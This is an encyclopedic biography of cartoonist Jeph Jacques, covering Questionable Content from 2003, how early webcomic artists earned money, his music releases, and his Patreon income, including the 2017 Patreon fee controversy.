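# Jeph Jacques: The Career of the Cartoonist Behind Questionable Content

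## Starting the comic and leaving the day job, 2003 to 2004

Jeph Jacques (born Jeffrey Paul Jacques in Rockville, Maryland, in 1980) is an American-Canadian cartoonist and musician. He writes and draws *Questionable Content* (QC), a comic strip about a circle of friends, some of them robots. He has published it free on the web since 1 August 2003, and describes it as "an internet comic strip about friendship, romance, and robots" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Jacques, Jeph*). The strip has been his full-time job since September 2004 and reached its 5,000th instalment in March 2023. Unlike many people who started web comics in the same years, Jacques has earned a living from a free strip, and has continued to do so as the ways of making money online have changed.

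### Webcomics and money in 2003

A webcomic is a comic that its author publishes first on the web, usually free to read. The form was about ten years old when Jacques took it up. Shaenon Garrity, who draws webcomics, writes in The Comics Journal's *The History of Webcomics* that the first comic with its own website was David Farley's gag panel *Doctor Fun*, in 1993. The number of webcomics grew rapidly around 1996, and over the next few years some artists began to make money. By the early 2000s webcomics included graphic novels, diaries and odd formal experiments, but the largest audiences still went to gag strips about video games, led by *Penny Arcade* and *PvP* (both from 1998). Garrity treats the gaming strips as the most visible example of the success of comics for people with one particular interest. *Unshelved*, a strip about librarians that began in 2002, was among the most successful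 webcomics of its time.

Many of these cartoonists had tried newspapers first. Strips normally reached newspapers through syndicates, companies that sell the same comic to many papers, and the syndicates were taking few risks. Jeffrey Rowland, who drew *Wigu*, collected about 35 rejection letters before he put his work online, as he recalled in The Verge's 2019 oral history, *Webcomics*. Jon Rosenberg, who started *Goats* in 1997, got one personal reply, from an editor who found his mix of human and animal characters confusing. Cartoonists could publish on the web without anyone's approval, but nobody paid them for the strips, and a surge of readers could be expensive. Dylan Meconis, another cartoonist of the period, remembered server bills of $400 after an important site linked to a comic.

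In 2002 Joey Manley founded Modern Tales, a network of sites that charged subscribers a monthly fee to read the archives, and for a while income from it covered most of Meconis's rent. Jacques and his friends instead kept their comics free and sold T-shirts. Jacques credits Richard Stevens of *Diesel Sweeties*, in his view the first to find "a reliable way to make money" from a free comic. Stevens took payments through PayPal and got his shirts through Kurt Brunetto, who owned his local comics shop in Connecticut. Stevens told Rowland about selling shirts, Rowland tried it too, and with little competition the shirts sold easily. According to Jacques, they "underwrote all of our comics for most of the early 2000s".

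Shirt sales could bring in little money. Ryan North, who launched *Dinosaur Comics* in February 2003, made $5 or $6 on a shirt and needed to sell three a day to live as a graduate student, or roughly $5,500 to $6,600 a year. After one weekend without a sale, he emailed his friends to ask whether he was finished. Advertising brought in more, but artists had little control over it. Zach Weinersmith, of *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*, lost 70 percent of his income in 2007 when an advertising company dropped many comics at once. Cartoonists could also sell printed books once they had drawn enough strips to fill one.

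Around 2002 Rosenberg began sharing a table at San Diego Comic-Con, a big American comics convention, with Stevens and others who called themselves Dumbrella. He thinks his comic would probably have stayed a hobby without their support.

### Answering telephones in Easthampton

Jacques returned to comics as an adult. As a child he had copied *Garfield* and *Peanuts* from the newspaper, and he later studied how Bill Watterson drew *Calvin and Hobbes*. He was an art student in high school and expected to study art at college, but he turned to music instead, he told the Yale Record (Witt, *Jeph Jacques*). He earned a music degree at Hampshire College in Massachusetts. In ComicMix's 2008 interview, *Jeph Jacques on ‘Questionable Content’*, he said he would tell his student self to take art and business classes, and that morning he was on his way to his first figure-drawing class in ten years.

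In 2003 Jacques was answering telephones at a local newspaper in Easthampton, a small town in western Massachusetts. The job left him with an internet connection and a lot of free time, and he read webcomics "as something to do", he told *The Boston Globe* in 2008. He cared about indie rock, and he had told the same paper in 2007 that he had never seen a comic that dealt with it. That was true only if indie rock is taken to exclude punk, because one of the strips he admired most, Mitch Clem's *Nothing Nice To Say*, was about punk and showed that jokes about bands could work.

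Jacques already had a blog and had played in bands. He told The Daily Illini, a student newspaper, that in a band he had to rely on other people to follow through before he could express anything. He could make a comic alone. He spent between a month and six weeks working out characters and a story, and came up with "this kind of depressed guy and his robot". He expected to continue the comic for two years.

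The depressed guy is Marten Reed, an indie-rock fan who dislikes his office job. The first strip, "Employment Sucks", introduces Marten and Pintsize, his AnthroPC (the strip's early word for a small, talking, self-aware companion robot). Pintsize is foul-minded and disruptive, and he makes many of the jokes. Jacques has called Marten "a little bit autobiographical". When Jacques began the strip, he too had a dead-end job, few friends and no clear idea what to do with his life. He included robots because he would prefer to live in a world that had them.

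Faye Whitaker first appears in strip 3. She is sharp-tongued and quick, and she moves in with Marten after accidentally burning down her apartment. Jacques has said that he didn't plan her; she "showed up" and gave him ideas that a man and a robot could not. Marten wanted to be with her, but something always got in the way, so the strip had a romance from very early on alongside the music jokes, which Jacques later let fade.

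Jacques got the idea of building jokes on references to his own interests from *Penny Arcade* and *Nothing Nice To Say*, though he referred to bands where *Penny Arcade* referred to games. He tried to copy the clean line of *Nothing Nice To Say* and John Allison's *Scary Go Round*. He did not think he had any natural talent for drawing, and the first strips are crude compared with the later ones. He redrew some of them in his newer style for the first printed collection, partly because he no longer had high-resolution copies. He judged the writing more kindly. When asked in 2008 for his favourites from five years of work, he named two strips, one of them number 71, from the first year.

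Sources differ on how many strips Jacques posted on the first day. The Daily Illini reported four, while Jacques told ComicMix in 2008 that it was "six or ten, I forget". He then posted two a week until strip 16, when he increased to three. He would have reached that strip in about three to six weeks, depending on the starting number, so he was already adding to his workload while still employed and with no sign yet that the comic would make money.

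### Links, guest strips and a staged feud

New webcomics got most of their readers from other webcomics. Cartoonists kept lists of recommended strips on their sites and wrote news posts under each day's comic, and a mention from a popular cartoonist could bring many new readers. Early on, Allison linked to QC from *Scary Go Round*, and Rowland linked to it from *Wigu*. In his own news posts, Jacques thanked people who linked to him and linked back to them.

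He also joined Dayfree Press, a collective that Neil Gustavson had founded in 2003 to help a small group of web cartoonists promote one another. Each member's site carried an advertisement that rotated through the other members' comics, and the collective's front page linked to all of them. Readers could follow these links from one comic to another. The links also helped the comics rank higher in Google, which at the time ranked pages largely by how many other sites linked to them.

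The best-documented promotion from this period is a quarrel that Jacques staged with Sam Logan, another Dayfree member, who draws *Sam and Fuzzy*. On 7 July 2004 Logan announced in his news post that he was picking a fight with his "good buddy" Jacques. His complaints included that Jacques had more readers and looked shifty. That evening Jacques opened a thread on Logan's forum called "Sam Logan is a Scoundrel and a Poltroon", accusing Logan of running hobo fights in his basement. The next day he declared the rivalry to his own readers under strip 151. Readers of both comics joined in and tried to outdo the insults. The posts linked to the rival's site, and the Dayfree advertisement on Jacques's page that day was for *Sam and Fuzzy*.

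Jacques and Logan next drew guest strips for each other. A guest strip runs in place of the host's usual comic, with a link to the guest's site, and the host often returns the favour later. In Logan's strip for QC, Faye keeps trying to tell Marten "I lo—" but is interrupted each time, until it turns out that she has lost one of his albums. Jacques thought it captured everything in his comic. In November 2004 he drew a strip for Logan in which Marten, Faye and Pintsize visit the bookshop where Logan's characters work, and Fuzzy sets fire to the books of Arthur C. Clarke. They kept the joke going for years, and shared a convention table in 2007 while claiming to be mortal enemies.

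The comics scholar Leah Misemer made the feud the centre of a 2019 article on early webcomics. She called this way of working "cooperative competition", in which artists compete better for readers' attention by helping their rivals. The term fits what Jacques and Logan did, though the gain in search-engine ranking was slight, according to the summary of Misemer's argument in The Comics Journal's *The Infinite Canvas and MS Paint Adventures*. If Logan was serious about one item on his list, Jacques already had the larger audience in July 2004, so the exchange may well have sent more new readers to *Sam and Fuzzy* than to QC.

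Not everyone in these groups wanted a business, either. Stewart-Taylor's *Boxcar Comics and Community Affiliation* describes Boxcar, a rival collective that began in 2005, whose members were students and people with day jobs. They linked to local bands and to friends who could do nothing for their traffic. Clem, who had left Dayfree for Boxcar, drew the strip that Jacques had taken as a model. It had about 10,000 hits a day and found a print publisher, but he worked in low-paid customer service while drawing it. A decent audience and helpful colleagues were not enough to make a living, because the artist also had to want to sell things and be good at it.

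### Shirts, and the end of the day job

Jacques was good at selling merchandise. He drew characters such as Marten and Faye in T-shirts with his own slogans or pictures, then sold the same shirts to readers, so the comic was in effect free advertising. This also suited a strip about indie-rock fans, because its readers were used to showing their tastes on their T-shirts. By 2004, according to a 2009 *Los Angeles Times* report, he was earning enough from merchandise and advertising to live on.

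In September 2004, at about strip 178, Jacques began publishing every weekday. He had averaged a little more than three strips a week over the previous thirteen months or so, which was close to his schedule.

Accounts of how the job ended differ. In one, based on his news post under strip 174, Jacques lost the job on 4 September and then decided to try to live on shirt sales. In the other, based on his post under strip 178, he left so that he could draw five strips a week. His later comments are more consistent with the second account. He told ComicMix in 2008 that he could probably have "quit my horrible job six months earlier than I actually did", and he dated his full-time work from 1 September, three days before the first account says he lost the job. He probably did resign, but the exact date he gave is weak evidence, since he was speaking four years later and could not remember in the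 same interview how many strips he had started with.

His remark about the six months implies that he could have left his day job around March 2004, when the strip was seven months old. He was judging in hindsight, and nobody seems to have published his sales from that spring.

Jacques was among the first webcomic artists to live from their work, perhaps in the first few dozen, but the evidence does not support a more exact rank. Some cartoonists were making money from webcomics before 2000, and Jacques has always said that he followed Stevens. He told The Daily Illini that when he started, only a "small handful" of webcomic artists could support themselves from their comics. Most of the people around him went full-time later. Rowland was laid off in 2004 after a spider bite left him unable to walk. He went full-time only after George W. Bush's re-election that November, when a shirt he designed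 in response sold 1,000 copies in a month. Randall Munroe worked on NASA contracts until 2006. In xkcd's *Many news things, some overdue* (2006), he told his readers that the agency had run out of money to rehire him just as T-shirt orders were getting too heavy to handle alongside a job. By Stewart-Taylor's account, Logan was earning as much from *Sam and Fuzzy* as from his magazine job by 2012, when the magazine closed.

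Rowland turned the work of packing and mailing shirts into a company, TopatoCo, named after a superhero potato that he and Allison had invented in an online chat. He had begun by having shirts made and mailed for other artists, who forwarded him their orders by email. He moved from Oklahoma to Easthampton, near Stevens and Jacques, and drove boxes of shirts up from Connecticut on the roof of his car. TopatoCo went on to handle merchandise for Jacques and many other webcomic artists. Several more cartoonists moved to the town, and Stevens remembers five or six years when people who otherwise worked alone had colleagues to drink with.

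Dayfree Press became less important over time. Jacques still belonged to it in the summer of 2008, when members went to San Diego together. Years later, a reader recalled in a message to Logan that the arrangement "went away eventually".

By then Jacques no longer wanted newspaper syndication, which Rowland and Rosenberg had once applied for. He told *The Boston Globe* in 2008 that he would once have tried to get QC syndicated, but that he did not want to give up editorial freedom. He did not object to earning money. He told ComicMix that artists sell out only when they put money ahead of good work, and that "everybody needs to eat". But he was already making a living, and a syndicate would have given an editor a say in the strip, whereas on his own he wrote and drew the next day's instalment most evenings and posted it when he finished, sometimes at three in the morning.

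## From music jokes to an ensemble comedy, 2005 to 2013

Jacques had no editor, so he could change what the strip was about while it ran. The first thing he dropped was the indie-rock humor that had given him his niche, partly because, as he told ComicMix in 2008, the jokes dated the strip. Time passes much more slowly for his characters than for his readers. In January 2006, when the comic was almost two and a half years old, he guessed in a LiveJournal fan group that no more than six months had passed in the story. He thought it odd to have Marten and Faye discuss the new Arcade Fire record and then, two weeks later in their time, an even newer one.

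Readers also kept complaining that they had never heard of the bands, and Jacques was finding it easier to be funny about people who wanted to kiss each other than about Built to Spill, an indie band from Idaho. Dreilinger reported in *Toons Online* in the summer of 2006 that band members often emailed Jacques to thank him for the new listeners his mentions brought them. But Jacques also wrote about his favourite bands on his LiveJournal blog, which had more than 3,700 registered followers, so he could cut back on music in the strip and still recommend records.

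Jacques has given two accounts of how deliberate the move away from music jokes was. In 2008 he said it was "never a conscious decision". In late 2014, according to Cook's *Jeph Jacques Talks Mental Health, Sexuality, and Trans Characters in Questionable Content*, he said he had decided to stop making indie-rock jokes but did so gradually. He gave the first account closer to the events, and by either account he never set a date for dropping the jokes.

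### "The Talk"

The romance changed much more abruptly. Jacques had first planned QC as a simple romantic sitcom that would end when Marten and Faye had a serious conversation and got together. The two years he had allowed for it ran out in August 2005, at about strip 416. In the Yale Record interview that appeared under Witt's byline, he recalled that as strip 500 approached he kept postponing the conversation because he had grown fond of the characters and didn't want to stop. He was also earning his living from the comic by then, which he called "a small but not insignificant factor".

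He could not postpone it for ever without repeating himself. But if he made Marten and Faye a couple, the comic might go downhill once its main romantic tension was gone, which ComicMix's interviewer called the *Moonlighting* effect, after the 1980s television series. Jacques spent a long time looking for a way to avoid this, and in the end he let them have the conversation but not get together.

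"The Talk" is a story arc that begins at strip 500, in late 2005. In it, Faye tells Marten about her father's suicide, which she witnessed. Jacques spent six strips on the subject and added a note to his readers. It was the first serious story in a comic that had run on jokes and near misses, and by the end it was clear that Marten and Faye would stay friends.

Jacques wrote the arc's two weeks of comics, or ten strips at his weekday rate, in about 45 minutes early one morning. A single script could take him as long as six hours in those years, so he had probably worked out most of the conversation while putting off writing it.

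Jacques said he was "terrified that I was killing the golden goose", and he expected the audience to peak with that story. In July 2008 he estimated that the comic's traffic had roughly doubled since then. In January 2011 The Daily Illini put the readership at more than 400,000 people a month. The story may not have won him these readers, since the comic might have grown anyway, and Jacques allowed that he might just have been lucky. But he soon replaced any readers he lost over it. Cook, who reread the whole archive in five days before interviewing him, advised newcomers daunted by its length to start at strip 500.

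### More people to write about

Marten was now free to date someone else. Dora Bianchi, a bisexual former goth, had been in the strip since number 75. She owns Coffee of Doom, the café where Faye worked. She and Marten became a couple and stayed together until strip 1799, in late 2010, when her difficulty trusting him ended the relationship. Their relationship let Jacques write about what happens after two people get together, which his original ending would have left out. Faye had a romance with Dora's brother Sven, and Jacques said in 2008 that he was pleased with how it began.

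Hannelore Ellicott-Chatham first appeared in strip 515, three weeks of strips after "The Talk" began. She lives upstairs from Marten and Faye, hardly sleeps, and has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that includes a terror of dirt. Jacques told ComicMix that she was the first human character he had created whose motives had nothing to do with romance. She is only trying to get through the day. Jacques has much milder OCD himself, though it is sometimes a problem, and he gave her some of his own tics and experiences.

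Jacques also felt free to be cruel to Hannelore because she always recovers, and he compared her to Wile E. Coyote, who survives every fall. The jokes could easily have offended people with her disorder, but Jacques said that many of them had sent him touching emails because they recognised themselves in her. People who disliked the jokes may not have written to him. He estimated that before she appeared, about 80 percent of the people who asked him for a sketch at conventions wanted Pintsize, and that by 2008 the same share wanted Hannelore. At one convention, a couple asked whether they could name their baby after her. He agreed, and later met the child.

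Jacques estimated that Pintsize had been becoming less prominent for about four of the strip's first five years, because Jacques preferred writing about people to writing robot jokes all the time. Robots later became central to the comic again.

Tai Hubbert, who first appears in strip 691, is Marten's boss at the library of "Smif College". The name is a joke on Smith College in Northampton, Massachusetts, the town where Jacques set the comic. He modelled Tai's busy love life on a college friend's. Marigold Farmer, a shy video-game player and anime fan, arrived in strip 1413, in 2009. Jacques used her to write about his own social anxiety and his interest in games, and he told the Yale Record that she was his favourite. He found Padma, another later arrival, surprisingly hard to write.

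Many of the new characters brought a workplace, a hobby or more friends into the comic. Jacques told Cook that the comic was at first mostly about Marten, then about Marten and Faye, then about everyone they knew, and finally about several overlapping social circles. By late 2014 it had more than 30 recurring characters. A large cast suited the way he worked. He told the Yale Record that on a good day he could put a couple of characters in a room and let them start talking. Thirty characters allow 435 different pairs. He tended to follow whoever interested him at the time.

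The large cast could also slow the story considerably. Jacques said he could spend 30 strips, or six weeks of publishing, on a single day in the story. When Hannelore took her friends to the space station where her father had raised her, Jacques was surprised that the story was still set there three months later.

Several of these characters have mental-health problems. When Cook asked why, Jacques answered that he was probably "exorcising my own demons". He said he had dealt with all of the problems himself, though usually not to the extremes he put his characters through.

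A reader commenting under the ComicMix interview complained that the characters were all one type and nearly all young, white and thin. Others replied with counterexamples such as Tai. Jacques had said in the interview that the real Northampton was mostly young, liberal, white and college-educated, and that his cast reflected this. But six years later he told Cook that he did not have enough people of colour in the comic, so the complaint about race was fair.

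### Recognition, 2004 to 2008

Jacques's fellow cartoonists nominated the strip for at least one Web Cartoonists' Choice Award every year from 2004 to 2008, when the awards ended. QC won six, including Outstanding Romantic Comic three years in a row. Other cartoonists evidently thought of it as a romance, despite its reputation for jokes about bands.

In 2006 Scott McCloud, a cartoonist known for his books on how comics work, cited QC in *Making Comics*, alongside *Penny Arcade*, *Fetus-X* and *American Elf*, as an example of the variety of genres and styles that the web had made possible. Jacques was a guest of honour that year at Albacon, a science fiction convention in Albany, New York. At the time, he was reducing the role of the strip's robot. The Create a Comic Project, a youth literacy programme in New Haven partly sponsored by Yale University, also used the strip in its teaching.

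### A working day in 2008

Jacques usually started at about seven in the evening by opening a blank text file and trying to think of something funny. This took no time if he had already had an idea in the shower that morning, and six hours on a bad day.

He then wrote from the first panel onwards. He put down all the dialogue he thought the strip needed and divided it into panels (typically four to six, according to SF Encyclopedia), adding or cutting lines to fit. When the script was finished, or close enough that it no longer made him angry, he began to draw. He kept changing the words as he drew, and the last panel often ended on a different joke from the one he had planned. He lettered the strip in Adobe Illustrator, where he also made any last changes to the dialogue, then put it on the site.

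Jacques had no buffer, the stock of finished strips that many cartoonists keep for when they are ill or busy. He thought he should have one, but as soon as he got one strip ahead, he took a day off and went to the bar. By that summer he was drawing a couple of each week's strips earlier in the day, partly to see people in the evenings.

This routine helps explain why the comic changed direction so easily. Jacques had a rough idea of the long-term story but made up the shorter arcs as he went. He had grown up on newspaper strips and thought in single instalments. If two characters were funny together one night, he could continue with them the next, because he had no finished strips to throw away. He told The Daily Illini that the story often went in the opposite direction from what he had planned.

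### How the drawing changed

Jacques changed his drawing style in the same piecemeal way. In March 2006 he told George Curtis of the website ComixTalk that the process was "basically survival of the fittest". He tried new things, kept and refined those that suited the look he wanted, and dropped the rest, sometimes within three or four strips and sometimes over a much longer period. At the time he was working on more varied "camera angles" and more detailed backgrounds, which he said were mainly a matter of patience. By 2008 he was basing almost all the outdoor backgrounds on photographs of real places.

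The characters' bodies and faces also changed as Jacques got better at drawing them the way he imagined them. Faye is very thin when she first appears in strip 3, although he had always pictured her as curvier. In July 2008, around strip 1190, a reader in the ComicMix discussion guessed that she wore about a US size 16. Hannelore looks calmer and more ordinary around strip 1515 than she does in strip 515. Jacques gradually made Marigold cuter after her debut in strip 1413.

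The first printed collection, published in 2010, covers strips 1 to 300 and includes some of the oldest strips in both their original and redrawn versions. *Questionable Content*, an online essay about the book, notes that the strips Jacques redrew tell almost exactly the same stories.

Jacques began by trying to copy the clean lines of two other webcomics, and had not yet read any manga (Japanese comics). By the time of the Yale Record interview, his biggest influence was Kiyohiko Azuma, who drew *Azumanga Daioh* and *Yotsuba*. Jacques admired Azuma's figures, which are recognisably manga but stand and move like real people, and joked that he would reach that standard in about twenty years. He took figure-drawing classes when he had time, to learn proportions and how people sit, stand and hold their arms. He used *The DC Comics Guide to Penciling* for composition, on the recommendation of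 Chris Hastings, who made the webcomic *Dr. McNinja*. He said he learned the rest by trial and error.

Jacques was already drawing on a computer in 2006, so he had no paper originals to sell to collectors. Dreilinger pointed out that he would have to sell Photoshop files instead. He used an ordinary graphics tablet, a flat pad for drawing while the picture appears on a separate monitor. By strip 1040, in 2007, he had a Wacom Cintiq, a screen that the artist draws on directly, which cost about $2,000. Jacques said that his drawings did not improve overnight, but that he worked faster and could use the time he saved to get better. In March 2021 he wrote on Twitter that he had been drawing in Clip Studio Paint, a program popular with comics artists, "for years now". He still used Photoshop for the final layout and some editing, but was thinking of giving it up.

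### Was it still the same comic?

Kogel (2013) used QC as a case study in a master's thesis at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. The thesis compares web and print editions of several webcomics, including *A Softer World* and *FreakAngels*, to see how the web affects the way comics tell stories. Kogel argued that QC had changed its style, characters and themes many times without marking where one episode ended and the next began, and was by then the same comic "in name only". The comic was crudely drawn and loose in 2005, looked more like manga in 2008, and was more experimental in 2012. Kogel found it hard to see all three versions as showing the same world and people.

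At five strips a week, those years correspond to roughly strips 260 to 520, 1050 to 1300 and 2080 to 2340. Kogel's case is strongest for the first gap, which includes "The Talk", most of the move towards manga and the arrival of the Cintiq. It is weaker for the second. Aaron Gertler, managing editor of the Yale Record, interviewed Jacques about a thousand strips after he got the Cintiq, and remarked that the characters' appearance had not changed much over the last thousand. Jacques replied that he was never satisfied, but had got used to his current style and was now working mainly on poses and composition.

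Jacques described the change to Cook as "mostly an organic shift". He said relationships had always been the core of QC and he had only begun writing about more of them. This explanation is convincing for the drawing, because a daily reader would have seen small adjustments where Kogel, comparing years far apart, saw different comics. It is less convincing for the story, because Jacques dated the comic's broader scope to strip 500, and he had written that arc in one sitting to keep the comic from ending.

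Kogel's phrase is an exaggeration when applied to the characters. In 2012 Marten and Faye were still roommates, Pintsize still lived with them, and Dora still ran the coffee shop. A reader who had stopped in 2005 would have found the drawings unfamiliar and the cast much larger, but could still have identified all four by name.

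## Music, side comics and money from readers, 2005 to 2026

Jacques had turned to comics partly because he could make them without bandmates. In 2005 he also began making metal records alone, under the name Deathmøle. He explained on Tumblr in 2011 that he "wanted to write and record a really stupid metal song", and he enjoyed it so much that he went on to write serious ones.

In the comic, Deathmøle is a band of three QC characters. Its name first appears in strip 554, from early 2006. Readers could listen to the band's songs, much as they could buy the T-shirts that Marten and Faye wore. Jacques posted songs on his LiveJournal and later released albums through Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell recordings directly to listeners. He wrote all the music himself, except for a cover on *Long Songs* of "Two-Step" by the band Low.

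Most of Jacques's music is post-metal, a largely instrumental style that builds heavy pieces out of a few repeated melodies. In *Deathmøle* (2012), Sarah reviewed his album *Meade's Army*, whose track titles refer to the Battle of Gettysburg, for the music site Scene Point Blank. She thought Jacques took few risks but wrote strong songs, shorter than most in the genre and with no padding. She thought less of the sound, because the guitars blurred together, the whole album sounded as if it came from the studio next door, and she had to turn the volume up unreasonably high to hear the end of one track.

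### Permanence

In August 2013 Jacques launched a campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to raise $9,500 for a professionally recorded album called *Permanence*. When it closed on 10 September, backers had pledged $141,115, almost fifteen times his goal, and he had passed all ten of the extra targets he had set along the way. Much of the money came from readers of QC, and an instrumental metal act without a popular comic would probably have raised far less.

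*Permanence* came out on Bandcamp in early 2014. *Deathmole Permanence* (MO, 2014), a user review on Sputnikmusic, describes an instrumental album for eight-string guitar, which reaches lower notes than a six-string. Quiet plucked passages give way to very heavy ones, sometimes within a single song. Jacques recorded the album in a week.

Jacques kept the name Deathmøle for about eleven years. Rocknerd's *Jeph Jacques, Questionable Content and Deathmøle* (2017) counts nine releases under it before he got tired of the joke. The reviewer, who had read QC since 2007, thought Jacques more impressive as a musician than as a cartoonist.

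### Stelliferous, Hakase and Sednoid

From December 2016 Jacques released his metal as Stelliferous, beginning with the album *North*. In July 2017 he also released *This was a mistake*, eight tracks of electronic music, as Hakase. The second Stelliferous album, *Canine Familiar*, followed in May 2018 with almost no promotion. Rocknerd's *Stelliferous* (2018) praised the mixing, which had been the weak point of *Meade's Army*, and singled out the ten-minute title track for moving between clean, jazzy guitar and heavy distortion.

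A later album, *Clathrate*, is about climate change. (A clathrate is an ice-like solid that can trap methane, a greenhouse gas.) Jacques told the music blog Throw the Dice and Play Nice that he did not deal with climate change in his daily comic because the people in QC's world have already solved it. He felt that writing the record was a healthier way to express his feelings than "just being anxious and depressed all the time".

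He had written most of *Clathrate* and was about to start mixing it properly when he got hearing aids, after about 25 years of poor hearing. After leaving the doctor's office, he stood in the parking lot for some 20 minutes, listening to noises he had not heard in years. When he played back his new tracks, he thought they sounded like garbage and realized he had never heard their highest frequencies. He rerecorded everything and started the mix from scratch, which added two months to the work. His poor hearing may also have contributed to the muddy sound Sarah had complained of on *Meade's Army*, which he made during those 25 years.

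In the same interview Jacques said that music was "always just going to be my hobby" unless something changed drastically. He found his old songs easier to return to than his old comics, in which he saw only the mistakes. He appears to have changed the name he records under again since then. In September 2026 the music link on the *Questionable Content* site led to a Bandcamp page under the name Sednoid, a term for a type of very distant object in the solar system.

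### indietits

Jacques launched the first of his side comics, *indietits*, anonymously on 1 April 2005. According to the fan-run Questionable Content Wiki, he wanted somewhere to put ideas that did not fit QC's setting. The characters were birds. He reused panels he had already drawn, and each strip was a stand-alone joke, so he had little to do beyond writing the words. That made the comic practical while he was already drawing five strips a week. He last updated it in September 2007.

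Seven years passed before he started another comic, and this time readers paid for it in advance.

### Patreon and *Alice Grove*

In 2014 Jacques joined Patreon, a site where supporters make recurring payments to creators, often of one or two dollars a month. He was already earning a living from QC and presented the campaign as a way to fund other projects. Granshaw reported in *The creator of Questionable Content has a few new tricks* that within four days more than 1,500 patrons had pledged a total of $5,304.51 a month. That is about $3.50 a month per patron, and nearly $64,000 a year in total before fees.

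The Kickstarter campaign had raised more than two years' worth of such pledges at once, but it was a one-time sum, and Jacques had to make an album in return. On Patreon he could expect roughly the same amount the next month, as long as few patrons cancelled.

Jacques had promised more work as the pledges rose. When they passed $5,000, he was committed to a digital edition of the first QC book with new commentary, a new song every month for a year, and a new comic that autumn, with a behind-the-scenes look for patrons. At $10,000, he would draw an extra QC strip each month about a character patrons chose by vote.

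Jacques began the new comic, *Alice Grove*, on 25 September 2014. It was a science-fiction story with extraterrestrials, set in a different universe from QC, and it appeared twice a week. Unlike QC, it had an ending, which Jacques published on 20 July 2017.

*Alice Grove* was much slower to make than QC. During its run, Jacques said he spent two to three hours a day on QC and three to four on *Alice Grove*. If he meant every weekday, each *Alice Grove* update took perhaps eight to ten hours, compared with two to three for a QC strip. Both comics together would then have taken 25 to 35 hours a week, close to the 30 to 40 he gave as his total.

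### walmart.horse and dord.horse

Early in 2015 Jacques bought the web address walmart.horse, which used one of the many new alternatives to .com and .org. The site showed a single picture of a horse in front of a Walmart store, with comical music. Walmart sent him a letter claiming that the address misled consumers and harmed its trademark, and gave him 14 days to stop using it, according to Consumerist's *Walmart Displeased With Walmart.Horse, Wants It Taken Down* (2015). Jacques replied that the site was an obvious parody and therefore fair use. He offered to add a disclaimer, or any other animals Walmart would like to see in the picture, according to Business Insider's *Wal-Mart just shut down this hilarious website*.

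Walmart instead filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles disputes over web addresses. Jacques gave the address up, and Walmart owned it by 19 May. No court ever ruled on his parody argument. By then the joke had reached many more people, largely because Walmart had objected to it.

That October he used another .horse address, dord.horse, for a new comic, *Derelict Orbital Reflector Devices*. Its two characters are sentient satellites, part of a swarm of 20 trillion that a civilisation built around its sun to collect energy. The builders left long ago, and the satellites have nothing to do but talk about what they are for. Every panel shows the pair in front of a white disc on a field of stars, with their speech above.

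SF Encyclopedia compares the dialogue in *Derelict Orbital Reflector Devices* to Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, a play in which two men wait for someone who never comes, and adds that Jacques evidently could not sustain it for long. He posted the strip daily for about a month, stopping on 19 November. The format left him very little to work with, though he was also drawing QC and *Alice Grove* and had just moved to another country. The strip let him write about machines that have only each other, whereas the many robots in QC have friends, jobs and a town full of people.

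### A third of his income

Jacques moved from Easthampton to Halifax, Nova Scotia, in September 2015. He could work from anywhere with an internet connection, and TopatoCo already handled his merchandise. Soon afterwards he gave a talk at Halifax Central Library about making a living from webcomics. The Signal, a Halifax news site, covered it in an undated article, *Artist Jeph Jacques has the keys to webcomic success*. In October 2025 the site labelled the article more than nine years old, so he must have spoken between October 2015 and October 2016.

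Jacques said that his profits came in equal parts from merchandise, advertising and Patreon. The first two had supported him since 2004. Patreon had grown to match each of them in about two years, and patrons were now giving him almost $8,000 a month. Fees on the site at the time took between 7 and 15 percent, so he would have kept roughly $7,000, which implies a total of about $21,000 a month from all three sources. He was surely rounding, so this is only a rough estimate.

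The timing helped him because his advertising income was under threat. People increasingly read webcomics on Facebook and other social media without visiting the artists' own sites, where the advertisements were. "Website traffic is going down, but I have more fans than anytime before", he told the audience. Other cartoonists had responded by setting up Facebook pages for their comics, but Jacques kept only his own site. Readers who saw QC elsewhere brought him no advertising income but could still become patrons.

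He now tried to have one comic written by noon, whereas in 2008 he had started work at seven in the evening. He still had no buffer of finished strips but hoped to build a small one over the next year.

The Signal also wrote that Jacques's employer had fired him in 2004. That supports the account that he lost his day job and makes his 2008 remark about quitting look less reliable.

### The fee that Patreon dropped

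By December 2017 Jacques had more than 5,000 patrons. The Washington Post reported that the average patron gave him between $1 and $2 a month. On 6 December Patreon announced a change that would have made small pledges much more expensive.

Until then Patreon had taken 5 percent for itself and a varying amount for payment processors out of the creator's share. Under the new plan creators would receive exactly 95 percent of each pledge, and patrons would pay the processing fees on top. Engadget (2017) and CBS News' *After outcry from artists, Patreon ends new fee plan* both give the new charge as 2.9 percent of the pledge plus 35 cents. That comes to about 38 cents on a $1 pledge and 64 cents on a $10 pledge.

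| Monthly pledge | New fee | Patron pays | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.38 | $1.38 | 38% |
| $2 | $0.41 | $2.41 | 20% |
| $5 | $0.50 | $5.50 | 10% |
| $10 | $0.64 | $10.64 | 6.4% |

Nearly all the harm came from the flat 35-cent charge, which applied to each pledge separately. Someone who gave $10 to one artist would pay $10.64, while someone who gave $1 each to ten artists would pay $13.80. Many patrons spread their money this way. Ryan North of *Dinosaur Comics* told Engadget that 392 of his 734 patrons gave $1 or less.

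Patreon wanted the flat charge because its new billing schedule would require many more card payments, and a $1 payment is expensive to process for its size. It had been billing most patrons once a month for all their pledges together, but people who joined late in a month were charged again on the first and complained about paying twice. Patreon therefore planned to bill each pledge on its monthly anniversary.

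The plan would have cost Jacques's patrons far more than he stood to gain. If he had 5,000 patrons giving $1.50 each, or $7,500 a month, they would have paid nearly $2,000 a month in new fees. If he had been keeping between 85 and 93 percent of the pledges, a rise to 95 percent would have brought him between $150 and $750 more a month. The Beat, a comics news site, gave an example in which a creator had been keeping only 80 cents of a $1 payment. If Jacques had been keeping that share, he would have gained $1,125 a month and could have lost almost one patron in six before he was worse off.

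So he might have come out ahead if nearly everyone had stayed, but patrons began to leave at once. Jacques told Engadget on 8 December that he had already lost 200 to 250 patrons, or 4 to 5 percent, before anybody had paid the new fee. North had lost about 6 percent. Creators asked to keep paying the fees themselves, but Patreon refused.

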